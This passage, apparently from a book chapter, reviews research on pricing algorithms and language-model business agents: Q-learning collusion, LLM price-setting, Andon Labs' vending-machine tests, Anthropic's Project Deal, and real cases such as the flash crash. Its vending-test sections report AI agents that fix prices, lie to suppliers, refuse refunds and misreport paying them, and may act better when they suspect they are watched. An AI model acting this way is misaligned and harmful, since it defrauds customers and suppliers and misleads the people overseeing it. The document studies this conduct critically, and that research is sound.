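At $1.78, either firm could raise its profit by about 10 per cent for one period by cutting its price to $1.58. To find out why the algorithms don't do this, Calvano and colleagues waited for them to settle, forced one to charge less for a single period and then let both continue as before.

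The other algorithm cut its own price in the next period, usually by about the same amount whatever the size of the forced cut. It dropped from $1.78 to about $1.54 even when the first algorithm had gone down only to $1.74. Both prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. The brief price war reduced the first algorithm's discounted profits by 3 to 4 per cent on average, and the cut was unprofitable in more than 95 per cent of cases.

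Two further tests support the view that this threat keeps prices high. Algorithms with no memory of past prices cannot punish a cut, and their profit gains were small. Making the algorithms less patient also reduced the gain, to 16 per cent at *δ* = 0.35. A gain of as much as 12 per cent could come from rounding the Nash price up to the nearest price on the list alone.

Each algorithm had only a table in which cutting the price after a period at $1.78 had a lower value than keeping it there. The algorithms could not communicate, nobody had programmed them to punish, and they had no model of a rival that might fear retaliation.

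### Collusion or a failure to learn

Many economists use "collusion" only for high prices that firms sustain by rewarding cooperation and punishing price cuts. High prices can also persist because the algorithms never learn that undercutting would raise their profits. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes found prices above the competitive level even among algorithms that had no memory or maximized only current profit, which rules out punishment as the explanation.

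In *Algorithmic collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023) replied that the cause was how those algorithms experimented. All the entries in the algorithms' tables started far too high. Whenever such an algorithm tries a price, the entry for that price falls, so it moves on to a price whose entry is still too high. Once the entries match the profits it has been earning, it stops experimenting, possibly before it has found the benefit of undercutting.

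One study compared algorithms that started with inflated profit estimates with algorithms that experimented at random, in a market where identical products cost $1 to supply and buyers would pay up to $2. Without memory, the algorithms with inflated estimates settled on prices well above cost, while those that experimented at random almost always settled at about $1.07, the lowest available price that covered the cost. When the random experimenters had a memory and gave future profits a high weight, they earned more than 80 per cent of monopoly profits and punished price cuts.

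This is a good answer for the 2020 experiment, but it also confirms that a technical choice most firms would never notice can determine whether customers pay a competitive price. The algorithms also punish a rival that raises its price, which Calvano and colleagues find puzzling but still count as genuine collusion.

Later theory explains how high prices can last without any threat. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) analyses Q-learning with limited experimentation, for any number of firms and any finite list of prices. After experimentation ends, the firms can stay at a high price because they have never learned the value of undercutting. The paper gives conditions for this outcome and a minimum probability that it occurs.

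Even simpler software can overcharge. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) studies firms that experiment with prices once, estimate demand from the results and then charge the price that looks most profitable. This can produce high prices without any punishment. In the Calvano market, at a price of $1.47, a firm that raises its price by 1 per cent alone loses about 3.1 per cent of its sales. If both firms raise their prices by 1 per cent together, each loses only about 0.3 per cent. A program that ignores its rival's price would estimate from such a trial that sales hardly depend on price.

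A competition authority would deal with a cartel differently from a program that had misread its market, but the distinction matters much less to the buyer. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) uses "algorithmic collusion" for any prices above the competitive level, and quotes an argument that the prices harm consumers whatever strategy or learning method produced them. Both kinds of high price are evidence that ignorant agents can do harm.

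### How long the learning takes

Q-learning is slow because it updates one entry at a time. In the middle of the range of settings that Calvano and colleagues tried, the algorithms needed 850,000 periods on average to settle. If they changed prices every five minutes, that would take about eight years.

Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel's main objection in *Artificial Collusion* is that Q-learning finds collusive strategies too slowly to matter to a firm. They add that the simulated firms all use the same algorithm with the same settings and start at the same moment, even though the first alternative pricing rule the researchers tried does better. Real firms would need something like a cartel agreement to synchronise so closely. They conclude that competition agencies do not yet have reason to be very suspicious of pricing algorithms, except when firms use them to carry out an agreement or design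 them to collude.

Calvano and colleagues had acknowledged that the algorithms learn slowly and offered partial answers. Profits start to rise long before the algorithms settle, and firms could do much of the training in a simulation before using the software. To test how well such training carries over, the researchers paired trained algorithms with new partners. The profit gain fell from 85 to about 20 per cent, then regained most of the lost ground in less than a tenth of the original learning time. This shortens the eight years to months, but the initial drop also shows that most of the cooperation was specific to one partner.

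The result also depends on how many prices a firm can choose from. In Klein's *Autonomous algorithmic collusion* (2021), Q-learning firms take turns setting prices. They reach steady collusive prices when the list is short, but as it grows they increasingly move through price cycles that still average above the competitive level. In Calvano and colleagues' market, a list of 100 prices reduced the profit gain to 70 per cent. These variations weaken the result but do not remove it, so the objections about speed and synchronisation are more serious. Those objections are reasons to doubt Q-learning as a forecast of what firms will do, but the experiments still show that an agent with no knowledge of customers can learn to overcharge them.

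### Language models with a price history and a profit goal

Large language models need no such training, because they have already learned general skills from text. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put two of them in nearly the same market for 300 periods. In each period, each model received the cost of its product, a price ceiling, the prices of both firms for up to 100 past periods, and its own sales and profits. It wrote notes for its next turn and then set a price. The researchers told each model to maximise long-run profit, but didn't mention collusion, give the demand formula or reveal that the rival was also a program.

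Fish and colleagues ran GPT-4 in this market 21 times with each of two prompts that differed in only a few lines. The first prompt repeated that the agent should not undermine profitability. The second suggested trying risky or aggressive options, and added that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold".

Both prompts led to prices above the competitive level. With the prompt about selling more, the average price in the last 50 periods was $1.69, a markup of 69 cents over cost, compared with 47 cents in the Nash equilibrium. This is a profit gain of about 55 per cent by Calvano's measure. With the prompt that repeated the profit goal, prices were clearly higher, sometimes above the monopoly level, and profits came close to the monopoly maximum. A shopkeeper could easily choose either wording without expecting it to affect prices.

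Fish and colleagues also told the agents to value early profits more than late ones, which should make a price cut more tempting. The average price hardly changed, and the agents wrote about price wars more often.

To test whether such notes affected prices, the researchers reset finished runs to an earlier period and replaced the agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war. This raised the next price by about 4 cents on average, while sentences about undercutting lowered it by about the same amount. The notes therefore have a small effect on the price, and only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the original plans mentioned price wars.

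The models also had far more information than their market interface gave them. Agents that had not received the line about selling more still consistently answered yes when Fish and colleagues asked them whether a lower price usually sells more. GPT-4's training data presumably also covered price wars. These runs show how an agent with broad background knowledge acts when it sees little of its market, so the Q-learning experiments are better evidence about agents without that knowledge.

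### Replications with newer models

In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, using the prompt that had led to the highest prices. The average price was $1.79, and profits were 43 per cent of the way from the Nash level to the monopoly level. The effect therefore persisted with a more capable model, although profits were well below the monopoly level that GPT-4 had approached.

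*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) objects that studies of this kind usually pit identical or nearly identical agents against each other in highly simplified markets. Fish and colleagues had partly tested this by giving the two firms different prompts. Both prices stayed above the competitive level, but the firm with the prompt about selling more charged less and earned more than its rival. A merchant who noticed this would have reason to switch to that prompt, which would lower prices. Both firms used GPT-4, so the test does not show what would happen between models from different companies.

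Fish and colleagues inferred punishment partly from how prices moved together. With the prompt that led to higher prices, when one firm's price fell by 10 cents, the other's next price was about 1 cent lower. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, point out that the prices of firms that only maximise current profit also move together. They calculate that such a firm would respond to a rival's price cut with a cut 29 to 44 per cent as large, so the observed correlation is weak evidence of punishment.

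Tran and Yu tested for punishment directly. They copied a running market, forced one agent in the copy to cut its price, and compared its rival's response with what happened in the original. Q-learning algorithms responded with cuts 1.3 times as large as the forced one, which supports Calvano and colleagues. Of nine language-model agents working only from prompts, only GPT-5.2 with the prompt from Fish and colleagues punished. It matched cuts almost exactly, but only two of its eight sessions looked like a cartel.

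Some of the other models seem to have charged high prices because of how they habitually handle numbers. Multiplying every amount of money by ten should not change a firm's strategy, just as switching from dollars to cents should not. But Qwen3-8B, a small open model, priced far above the monopoly level with the original amounts and almost exactly at it when they were multiplied by ten. Most of the agents that wrote about price wars never started one.

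Tran and Yu also trained a smaller model against two kinds of scripted rival. Against a rival that copied its last price, the model learned to keep its price high and never to punish a price cut, but it learned to match the cuts of a rival that kept undercutting it. They then paired each trained model with a copy of itself. In the runs they report in most detail, both pairs earned about 96 per cent of the extra profit a monopoly would bring, but only the model trained against the undercutting rival would have punished a cut, and it did so in just four of nine training runs. Customers would have paid much the same to either pair until a cheaper competitor arrived, when a seller that never responds to cuts would keep its high price and lose business.

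### Buyers and everyone else

In all these markets, buyers exist only as a formula that turns prices into sales. The Q-learning table has no entry for customers, their wants or their losses. Yet for every 100 potential customers, the algorithms learned to make about $20 in extra profit, which cost those customers $27.50. This is instrumental harm by the test used for the smelter, because the profit comes from the higher price and would disappear if buyers got their money back. An agent can therefore do instrumental harm without planning it or having any idea of the people it affects.

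The cost form of the impact claim fails here, as it did for the can-maker with market power. But the experiments provide no evidence about harm to people outside the market, because the simulations contain no such people. The claim that high prices are bad for everyone together also depends on leaving them out. For every 100 potential customers, the firms sell about 11 fewer units at $1.78 than at $1.47, and buyers and firms together lose $7.50. If making each unit harmed neighbours by more than about 65 cents, the neighbours' gain from the higher price would exceed that loss.

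## Experiments with language-model agents that run businesses and trade

The simulated pricing algorithms overcharged customers using only a table of numbers. Language models have learned about customers, contracts and competition law from text, so they start with far more knowledge than a business's prices contain. Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that tests AI agents, has put dozens of models in charge of the same simulated vending machine. The market interface is the same for every model, so the tests give some idea of how much an agent's conduct depends on things other than the interface.

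### A vending machine for a year

In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine in San Francisco for one simulated year. It searches the internet for wholesalers, orders from them by email, moves the stock from a storeroom to the machine and sets the prices. Sales depend on the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week. The machine's location costs $2 a day, and the test ends early if the agent fails to pay for more than ten days in a row. A full year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

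Andon Labs also runs real shops, and problems there inspired some of the obstacles the agent faces. Suppliers may quote absurd prices, change the terms of a deal or go out of business, and unhappy customers demand refunds. The agent can therefore negotiate with suppliers and customers and gain by misleading them, whereas a pricing algorithm can only set a price. The agent is told that it will be "judged solely on" its bank account balance at the end of the year.

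Vending-Bench Arena puts several of these agents at the same location. They can email each other, trade goods and send each other money, but Andon Labs scores each one on its own balance. In the July 2026 contest, according to the Japanese technology site TechFeed, the agents knew that their rivals were AI systems, but human names hid which model ran each machine. The agents could report a rival to the management, but every report received the same automatic reply and nobody intervened, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026).

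### Results from February to September 2026

Of the nine models in the table, the Opus and Fable models are Anthropic's Claude models, the GPT models are OpenAI's, and Grok is xAI's. Balances are averages from the solo test. The information on conduct comes mainly from three Andon Labs posts: *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) and *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). The July figures for refunds and broken truces come from TechRepublic's report on Andon Labs' results.

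| Model | Solo balance | Collusion with rivals | Suppliers | Customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | Organised a price cartel | Lied about orders and rival quotes | Refused refunds and lied about paying them |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Joined cartels in one contest, refused every invitation in another | Quoted real prices | Paid refunds |
| Opus 4.8 | Well below earlier Opus models | Fixed prices, but less often than earlier Claude models | No lies found | No lies about refunds found |
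| Fable 5 | Well below Opus 4.7 | Proposed every cartel in five games | Invented a rival quote | Considered skipping a payment because the customers were simulated |
| Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined cartels in all six games, broke 11 truces | Invented rival quotes | Paid $8.54 in refunds over six games |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | Broke two truces | No lies found | Paid $655 in refunds |
| Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Considered and rejected it about 30 times | Invented price histories | Refused refunds |
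| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | None | Lied about a quote, kept goods it had not paid for | Sold stock it had promised to withdraw |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | None | Lied about quotes, hid duplicate shipments | Refused most refunds |

Opus 4.6, tested in February, used most of the methods that later models repeated. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* describes how it agreed with its rivals to raise the price of bottled water to $3. It also steered competitors towards expensive suppliers and, several simulated months later, denied doing so. The website Claude World reports that the model told one supplier it bought more than 500 units a month from them alone, although it had also ordered from others. The supplier cut its prices by 40 per cent.

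By May, Opus 4.8 had stopped deceiving suppliers but still fixed prices. In one game it agreed to coordinate, raised its prices for the main drinks by about 34 per cent, and noted that the arrangement had held perfectly. When one rival undercut the agreed price, it wrote that it had deeper reserves and that the rival would run out of money first in a price war. A pricing algorithm needs hundreds of thousands of periods to learn to punish a price cut, but a language model can threaten retaliation by email before it has cut any prices.

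Fable 5, tested in June, proposed fixing prices again. It also planned to make a competitor dependent on it for wholesale stock so that it could dictate the competitor's prices.

It is hard to tell how much harm Opus 5 did by breaking 11 truces in July. A truce in a price war keeps prices up, so breaking one betrays the rival but may save customers money. The cartels are clearer evidence of harm to buyers. None of the three September models colluded, so they were an improvement by this measure.

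All three still deceived suppliers. Andon Labs calls a false statement a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model could see, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up. Opus 5.5 lied by this standard when it multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged those lower prices. In another run, it was paying $1.35 for a soda and asked its supplier for $1.00, but the supplier refused. It then told a second supplier in writing that it was already paying $1.00, and the second supplier matched that price. Grok 4.7 wrote in its notes that hiding duplicate shipments was a policy.

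A strict definition matters because language models often get facts wrong without gaining anything. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) uses a more mechanical check, in which a language model picks out every claim about identity, prices, balances, stock and past actions, and a fixed program compares the claims with the simulation's records. Balances need separate treatment because an agent's cash changes during the day, so an honest statement can differ from the recorded figure.

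### What the agents knew about the law

Several agents recognised that collusion was wrong and then took part in it. Fable 5 wrote that price-fixing was "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation". Later in the same run, it considered a pricing agreement with a rival that could pass as "market stabilization" and give it "plausible deniability". Opus 5 recognised that fixing prices could violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, but later moved towards similar arrangements, such as dividing up products or setting minimum prices.

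Opus 4.8 treated collusion mainly as a question of risk. Before joining one agreement, it checked whether a rival might report it and decided that the simulation's rules allowed price coordination. Another time, it declined because collusion was "probably against the rules". Andon Labs contrasts this with the older Claude Sonnet 4.5, which refused to collude on the grounds that ethics and integrity mattered more than short-term gains.

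In other cases the agent gave no sign of hesitation. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* quotes an email in which one vending operator invites another to charge $2.50 for snacks and sodas and $3.00 for water, and offers to share supplier contacts. In its reasoning, the agent lists this message as one of the day's tasks, along with placing an order and checking the bank balance.

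Knowing about a law or a harm therefore did not reliably stop these agents, but it did have some effect. Opus 5.5 could reject collusion thirty times only because it knew what collusion was, and Fable 5 refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to make it. Andon Labs speculates that Fable 5 avoided whatever was easiest to detect, not what would do the most harm. If so, it resembled the political agent at the smelter, which used its understanding of the council to keep its profits. Most of the misconduct was instrumental harm, because the money came directly from the supplier or customer who lost it.

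### Whether misconduct paid

Some individual lies appear to have been profitable. Buying sodas at $1.00 a can instead of $1.35 saves $350 per thousand. The second supplier might have agreed to $1.00 without the lie, but the first had refused an honest request for the same price.

Refusing refunds was worth much less. If Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol owed their customers about the same amount in July, Opus 5 saved $646 over six games, or about $108 a game. TechFeed gives final balances for that contest of about $7,400 for GPT-5.6 Sol, $7,000 for Opus 5 and $3,200 for Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. The $108 would be about 1.5 per cent of Opus 5's balance, and Opus 5 still finished behind GPT-5.6 Sol, which paid refunds. (TechRepublic gives $11,182 for the contest, but that is Opus 5's average from the solo test.) Opus 4.6 estimated in its notes that it had saved "hundreds of dollars" over the year by avoiding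 refunds. Even $500 would have been about 6 per cent of its balance.

Organising a cartel did not guarantee a good result. Fable 5 proposed all the collusion in its five games against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and finished behind both. Customers in the Arena nearly always choose the cheapest option, so if two agents agree to sell water at $3, a third can win nearly all the sales by charging $2.75.

The honest models' results show that an agent could do well without lying. GPT-6 Astra has the highest recorded solo balance, $15,515, and Andon Labs reports that it never lied. GPT-5.5 earned $494 less than Opus 4.6 in the solo test, but Andon Labs gives margins of error above $1,300 for both figures. In an Arena contest against Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 paid all its refunds and earned more, while Opus 4.7 ignored hundreds of requests. However, GPT-5.5 also took part in price cartels in that contest.

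These comparisons can't show whether GPT-5.5 or Astra would have earned more by lying, because the models also differ in business skill. Opus 4.8, for example, was more honest than Opus 4.7 and earned much less, partly because Opus 4.7 talked suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted. Opus 4.7 may have won some of that discount with invented quotes. But Opus 4.8 also sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers, including more than $9,000 for a "membership" in one run, and often left its machine mostly empty. It did much better when Andon Labs reduced how much it could reason, possibly because it had to condense its memory less often. A fairer test would run one model through the same year twice, once with an effective rule against false statements, and compare the balances.

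### The prompt, the simulation and the number of runs

A model told that only its bank balance counts may reasonably take this as permission to bluff. At least one version of the instructions went further and told the agent to do "whatever it takes". But many owners would give a business agent a similar goal without meaning to permit fraud, so the prompt is not an unrealistic test. It also doesn't determine the result, since Astra and Opus 4.6 had the same aim and behaved very differently.

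*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) uses three versions of a customer-service task to separate the effect of an incentive from that of an order. The first instructs the agent to handle a refund accurately and according to policy. The second adds a private note that cash refunds count against the agent's record, without mentioning deception. The third explicitly orders the agent to deceive. The second version still pushes the agent strongly, because the note also tells it to avoid paying "by any means available". A clear prohibition may have the opposite effect. TechRepublic cites a separate benchmark in which an instruction not to coerce anyone reduced the worst behaviour of all the models tested.

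The agents also often knew that they were in a simulation, and Fable 5 used this as a reason not to pay a customer. People who wouldn't cheat a supplier will still deceive their friends in a board game, so the same model might behave better in a real shop. It might also behave worse there, if it behaves well in simulations because it suspects a test and expects someone to read its messages. Opus 4.8's worry about being reported suggests that this is possible.

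The number of runs is small. Andon Labs ran 24 more games in its own business simulations to check the difference between Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 games, and Opus 4.8 did so in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally inclined to collude, a gap at least that wide would occur by chance about one time in ten. The change from Opus 5, which colluded in all six of its games, to Opus 5.5, which colluded in none of its four, is harder to attribute to chance. By the same calculation, a gap that wide would occur about one time in 200.

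But the two models had different opponents, and a cartel needs at least two members. *CoffeeBench* (2026) simulates a coffee trade in which two farmers, two roasters and two retailers negotiate for 90 days. In its misconduct experiment, the researchers gave both roasters the same revenue target and changed the model that ran the rival roaster. Whether misconduct occurred depended on the rival as well as on the firm that proposed it. Comparing how many cartels two models formed is therefore less informative when their opponents differed. The thirty occasions on which Opus 5.5 rejected collusion are better evidence, because it made those decisions itself.

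### Stronger and weaker agents in a real market

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 of the company's employees each received $100 and told a Claude model what they wanted to buy and sell. Agents then traded on their behalf for a week in December 2025, without human approval of any deal. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the goods in person.

Anthropic secretly ran the market four times with the same people and possessions. In two runs, including the one that counted, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person's agent had an even chance of using Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Random assignment separates the effect of the model from that of the person and the goods, which makes this a much better comparison than the vending contests.

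People with Opus completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku. Anthropic compared sales of the same item across the four runs and estimated that Opus sellers got $2.68 more on average than Haiku sellers, while Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers. Each difference was around 12 or 13 per cent of the average price of about $20. In one case, a broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Although the models were assigned at random, the price estimates could be biased because the agents chose which deals to make, and Opus may have found better opportunities.

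The deals a weak agent fails to arrange may be a more serious loss than the bad prices it gets. A bad price shifts money from one side to the other, but when a trade that would have benefited both sides doesn't happen, both are worse off.

People represented by Haiku, the weaker model, mostly did not notice their disadvantage. After the trading, Anthropic showed participants their results from all four runs without revealing which model had represented them. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated the deals 4.05 on average for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 the Haiku result. If people had no overall preference, a split at least that uneven would still occur about a third of the time. With so few people, the survey could easily have missed a modest preference for Opus, but it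 shows that the disadvantage was far from obvious. People who can't tell that their agent negotiates badly have little reason to replace it, so competition may not remove weak agents from the market.

Instructions made less difference than the choice of model. Some employees told their agents to negotiate aggressively, which had no clear effect on how often their goods sold or how much they paid for what they bought. Their goods sold for about $6 more, but almost entirely because they had set higher asking prices.

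The agents' broad knowledge also did not replace local knowledge of the kind Hayek described. One agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had. The interview had lasted less than ten minutes, and the agent could not have learned from the market what he owned.

The participants were volunteers who worked together, and Anthropic did not make the market especially competitive, so they had little reason to exploit each other. The experiment therefore gives evidence about unequal bargaining skill, but little about whether agents would lie when more money was at stake.

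### Crashes and fake sellers

Agents can also harm a market together without intending to. *Agent Bazaar* (Crow, 2026), a Princeton thesis, simulated two markets run by language models. In the first, "The Crash", companies sell to consumers and react to each other's prices so strongly that the market collapses. Letting them see more of the market's prices made this worse.

Crow calls that result counterintuitive, and it counts against a simple version of Hayek's reply, in which more price information leads to better decisions. A hypothetical example shows how it could happen. Five companies start by charging $10 for a product that costs $8 to make. If every company can see all the prices and each in turn charges 5 per cent less than the lowest, the fifth cut takes the price to $7.74, below cost. A company that saw only a few rivals would miss some of these cuts, so the price would fall more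 slowly. This is a problem of reaching equilibrium, and the first welfare theorem assumes the market is already there.

In the second simulation, "The Lemon Market", individuals sell to each other. One dishonest participant controls many seller accounts that appear independent and fills the market with fraudulent listings. Buyers have to judge the goods from their descriptions and from patterns in the prices. A price can't show whether a listing is honest, because the fraudster can charge what an honest seller would. Unlike the crash, this harm requires deliberate deception, and the fake accounts help the fraudster only because buyers mistake them for separate people.

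Most of the models Crow tested failed to prevent either problem. How badly they failed varied by model but did not depend on size. Crow then designed companies instructed to favour stable prices and buyers instructed to be suspicious. Both improved the results but remained fragile when the market became harder.

Training worked better. Crow trained a nine-billion-parameter model in progressively harder conditions, and it scored higher than every other model in the study, including much larger ones, on a measure that combines market stability, honesty, consumer welfare and profit. *Agent Bazaar* (2026), a research paper on the same simulations, calls what this score measures "economic alignment". It argues that developers should extend alignment beyond making one agent follow its owner's intentions to include keeping markets stable and protecting people's welfare.

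Crow concludes that economic alignment is independent of general ability and that developers can train for it directly. The second conclusion has better support, at least within the simulation. The small model had been trained for this kind of market and the larger ones had not, so its lead does not show how it would behave in a market its training did not cover.

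## Observations of price-guided systems in real markets

Real markets, unlike most simulated ones, affect neighbours, officials and future generations. But researchers cannot rerun a real day without the program they suspect of causing a problem, so how they separated its effect from other causes matters as much as the size of the effect. Most of the evidence comes from simple software or from companies run by people, which resemble AI agents only in that they act on information from a market.

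### A sale that ignored the price

On 6 May 2010, a US mutual fund company used a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shareholdings against a fall. An E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. According to *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a report by staff at the two US market regulators, the CFTC and SEC, the program was set to target 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, "without regard to price or time".

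Volume is a rough guide to how much a market can absorb, and that afternoon it was misleading. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and resell within seconds, traded nearly 140,000 contracts while holding only a few thousand between them. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* quotes the finding that the program reacted to the extra volume by selling faster, although buyers who would hold the contracts had arguably not yet absorbed its earlier orders. For example, if 10,000 contracts change hands in one minute, the program sells 900 in the next. If fast traders pass contracts back and forth until volume reaches 20,000, the program sells 1,800, even though no new investor wants to own any.

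The program sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes. By then the remaining buy orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 per cent of the number at the start of the day. The exchange's safety system paused trading for five seconds, after which the price stabilised and began to recover.

People who had never traded an E-mini also lost money. Falling prices set off stop-loss orders, which are instructions to sell a share once it drops to a chosen price. In 20 minutes, investors made more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds at prices at least 60 per cent away from those at 2:40 p.m. The exchanges later cancelled these trades, but not that of a small investor who sold 1,000 shares at $20 instead of $40. She lost $20,000 to the buyer. The mutual fund company received less for its own contracts as the price fell, but it paid nothing for her loss.

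The crash is weak evidence against Hayek's reply, because the program did not use prices. A seller that watched the price would have had reason to slow down as buyers disappeared. But the stop-loss orders did respond to prices, and they made the fall worse because they reacted to a brief shortage of buyers the same way they would to bad news about a company.

In *The Flash Crash* (2017), Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues used trading records from more than 15,000 accounts to find out who bought and sold. They chose the 16 most active intermediaries from the three days before the crash, so that the crash could not influence the choice. These high-frequency traders never held more than about 4,000 contracts combined, far too few to absorb the sale. As prices fell, their trading tracked prices much as it had on earlier days, whereas slower market makers changed their pattern. In a 2014 draft, Kirilenko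 and colleagues concluded that the fast traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it by demanding immediate trades ahead of others.

The market was already unusually volatile, so it might not have stayed calm without the sale. Kirilenko and colleagues draw no causal conclusion from the link between holdings and prices, because each affects the other. In 2015, US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader, with manipulating the same market on the day of the crash by placing large orders he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty in 2016. The sale is therefore a likely cause of the crash but probably not the only one.

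### An advertisement that cost more to show to women

The sell program did damage by ignoring prices, but software can also produce a result nobody wanted by following them exactly. Lambrecht and Tucker (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias?*, analysed a field test of an advertisement for careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics that ran in 190 countries and was meant for men and women alike. The delivery software looked for the most cost-effective way to show the advertisement, and it reached more men than women.

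The 2019 journal version of *Algorithmic Bias?* explains the gap by the price of advertising. Many advertisers want to reach younger women, so showing ads to these women costs more. Suppose the careers advertiser bids 5 cents for each of 10,000 slots on women's screens and 10,000 on men's. If rivals bid more for 6,000 of the women's slots and 4,000 of the men's, the advertisement is shown 4,000 times to women and 6,000 times to men. This can happen even if nothing in the software links gender to engineering.

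Lambrecht and Tucker considered other explanations, such as software that had learned discrimination from its data or its users. But women who saw the advertisement were more likely than men to click on it, so the software was not responding to women's lack of interest. Other large platforms also charged more to reach women. These findings make price a convincing explanation, although the test involved only one advertisement.

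The people who lost out were women who might have wanted the information but never saw it. The price of an advertising slot reflects what another advertiser, perhaps a cosmetics company, expects to earn from it, but not what the woman might gain from hearing about a career, because she is not a bidder. The career advertiser would notice the gap only from a breakdown of who had seen the advertisement, not from its total bill.

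It is harder to say how much harm this did, partly because Lambrecht and Tucker measured who saw an advertisement, not who got a job. The effect also works through prices, like the bicycle factory's metal bill, and the cosmetics company's customers may have gained from what they saw instead. Someone who cares only about efficiency might accept the result. The objection is mainly about fairness, which the software could not have assessed from the cost of a slot.

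### Petrol stations with pricing software

German petrol stations must report every price change to a public database, so pricing software can track local rivals' prices minute by minute. Such software became widely available in Germany in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (*Journal of Political Economy*, 2024), Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu studied its effect on margins, the difference between what a station charges for fuel and what it pays for it.

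The researchers had no list of stations that used the software, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in behaviour, such as more frequent price changes and faster responses to rivals. But a station might adopt the software because its local market was already changing. To separate the software's effect from the effect of those changes, they used adoption by the brand's other stations, which suggests a decision at headquarters and should have little to do with local conditions at any one station.

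Margins rose at stations with nearby competitors but not at isolated ones. If the gains had come only from better estimates of what drivers would pay, isolated stations should have gained too. In places with exactly two stations, margins rose only when both adopted the software. The 2020 working paper put the average increase at 9 per cent for stations with competitors, and at 28 per cent where both of two stations adopted. For a station that previously earned 8 cents a litre, a 28 per cent increase adds 2.2 cents a litre, or about €1.12 on a 50-litre tank.

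Drivers paid this money to the stations, and no station had to compensate drivers who bought less. The pattern resembles the collusion that Calvano and colleagues found in simulations. Margins took about a year to rise after both stations had adopted the algorithms, which is consistent with slow learning and weakens the objection that such algorithms learn too slowly to matter. But the researchers could not inspect the programs, and the managers may also have spent that year learning that price cuts no longer won many customers.

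### Damage missing from the electricity bill

The people harmed by Bitcoin mining may never learn that a mine exists. Miners run computers that compete to add the next set of transactions to the currency's public record, and the winner receives new coins. A mining program needs little information beyond the price of a coin, the price of electricity and the difficulty of winning. It can switch the machines on whenever the expected reward exceeds the cost of running them.

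The system adjusts the difficulty so that new coins appear at a steady rate however many computers take part. Suppose miners receive 900 coins a day and each is worth $40,000. Competition can lead them to spend up to $36 million a day on electricity and machines. If the coin price doubles, they can spend up to $72 million a day but still receive only 900 coins. In the tin example a higher price led people to use less tin, whereas a higher coin price makes miners use more electricity for the same output.

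Jones, Goodkind and Berrens estimated the resulting climate damage in a 2022 article in *Scientific Reports*. They multiplied the electricity used by the emissions per unit of electricity, and valued the damage at $100 per tonne of carbon dioxide. On average, each dollar's worth of Bitcoin mined from 2016 to 2021 caused 35 cents of damage, though in May 2020 the figure was $1.56. Damage per coin increased over the period, reaching $11,314 in 2021.

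The average of 35 cents in climate damage per dollar of coin mined comes from a calculation, not an experiment, and depends on the value chosen for a tonne of carbon. It would be 17.5 cents at $50 a tonne and 70 cents at $200. Comparing the damage with the coins' market value leaves out what people gain from using the network. But miners spend much of each dollar on machines and power, so the damage should be compared with what remains after those expenses, plus the users' gains. The miners' electricity bills did not include the damage unless a carbon price applied to the power they bought.

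In a 2025 study in *Nature Communications*, Guidi, Dominici and colleagues estimated that 34 large US Bitcoin mines used 32.3 terawatt-hours of electricity in a year, about a third more than Los Angeles, and that fossil-fuel plants generated 85 per cent of the additional power needed to supply them. Using air-pollution models, they also estimated that about 1.9 million people breathed measurably more fine particles from those plants, often hundreds of miles from the mines.

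Researchers choose cases like these because something looks wrong, so the cases don't show how common harm is. Muller, Mendelsohn and Nordhaus avoided this problem in *Environmental Accounting for Pollution in the United States Economy* (*American Economic Review*, 2011) by estimating air-pollution damage for every US industry. They modelled how an extra tonne of each pollutant travels from its source to people downwind, and put a money value on the resulting deaths, illness and lost crops. They multiplied these values by each industry's emissions to get its total damage, then compared that with its value added, which is an industry's sales minus what it buys from other businesses.

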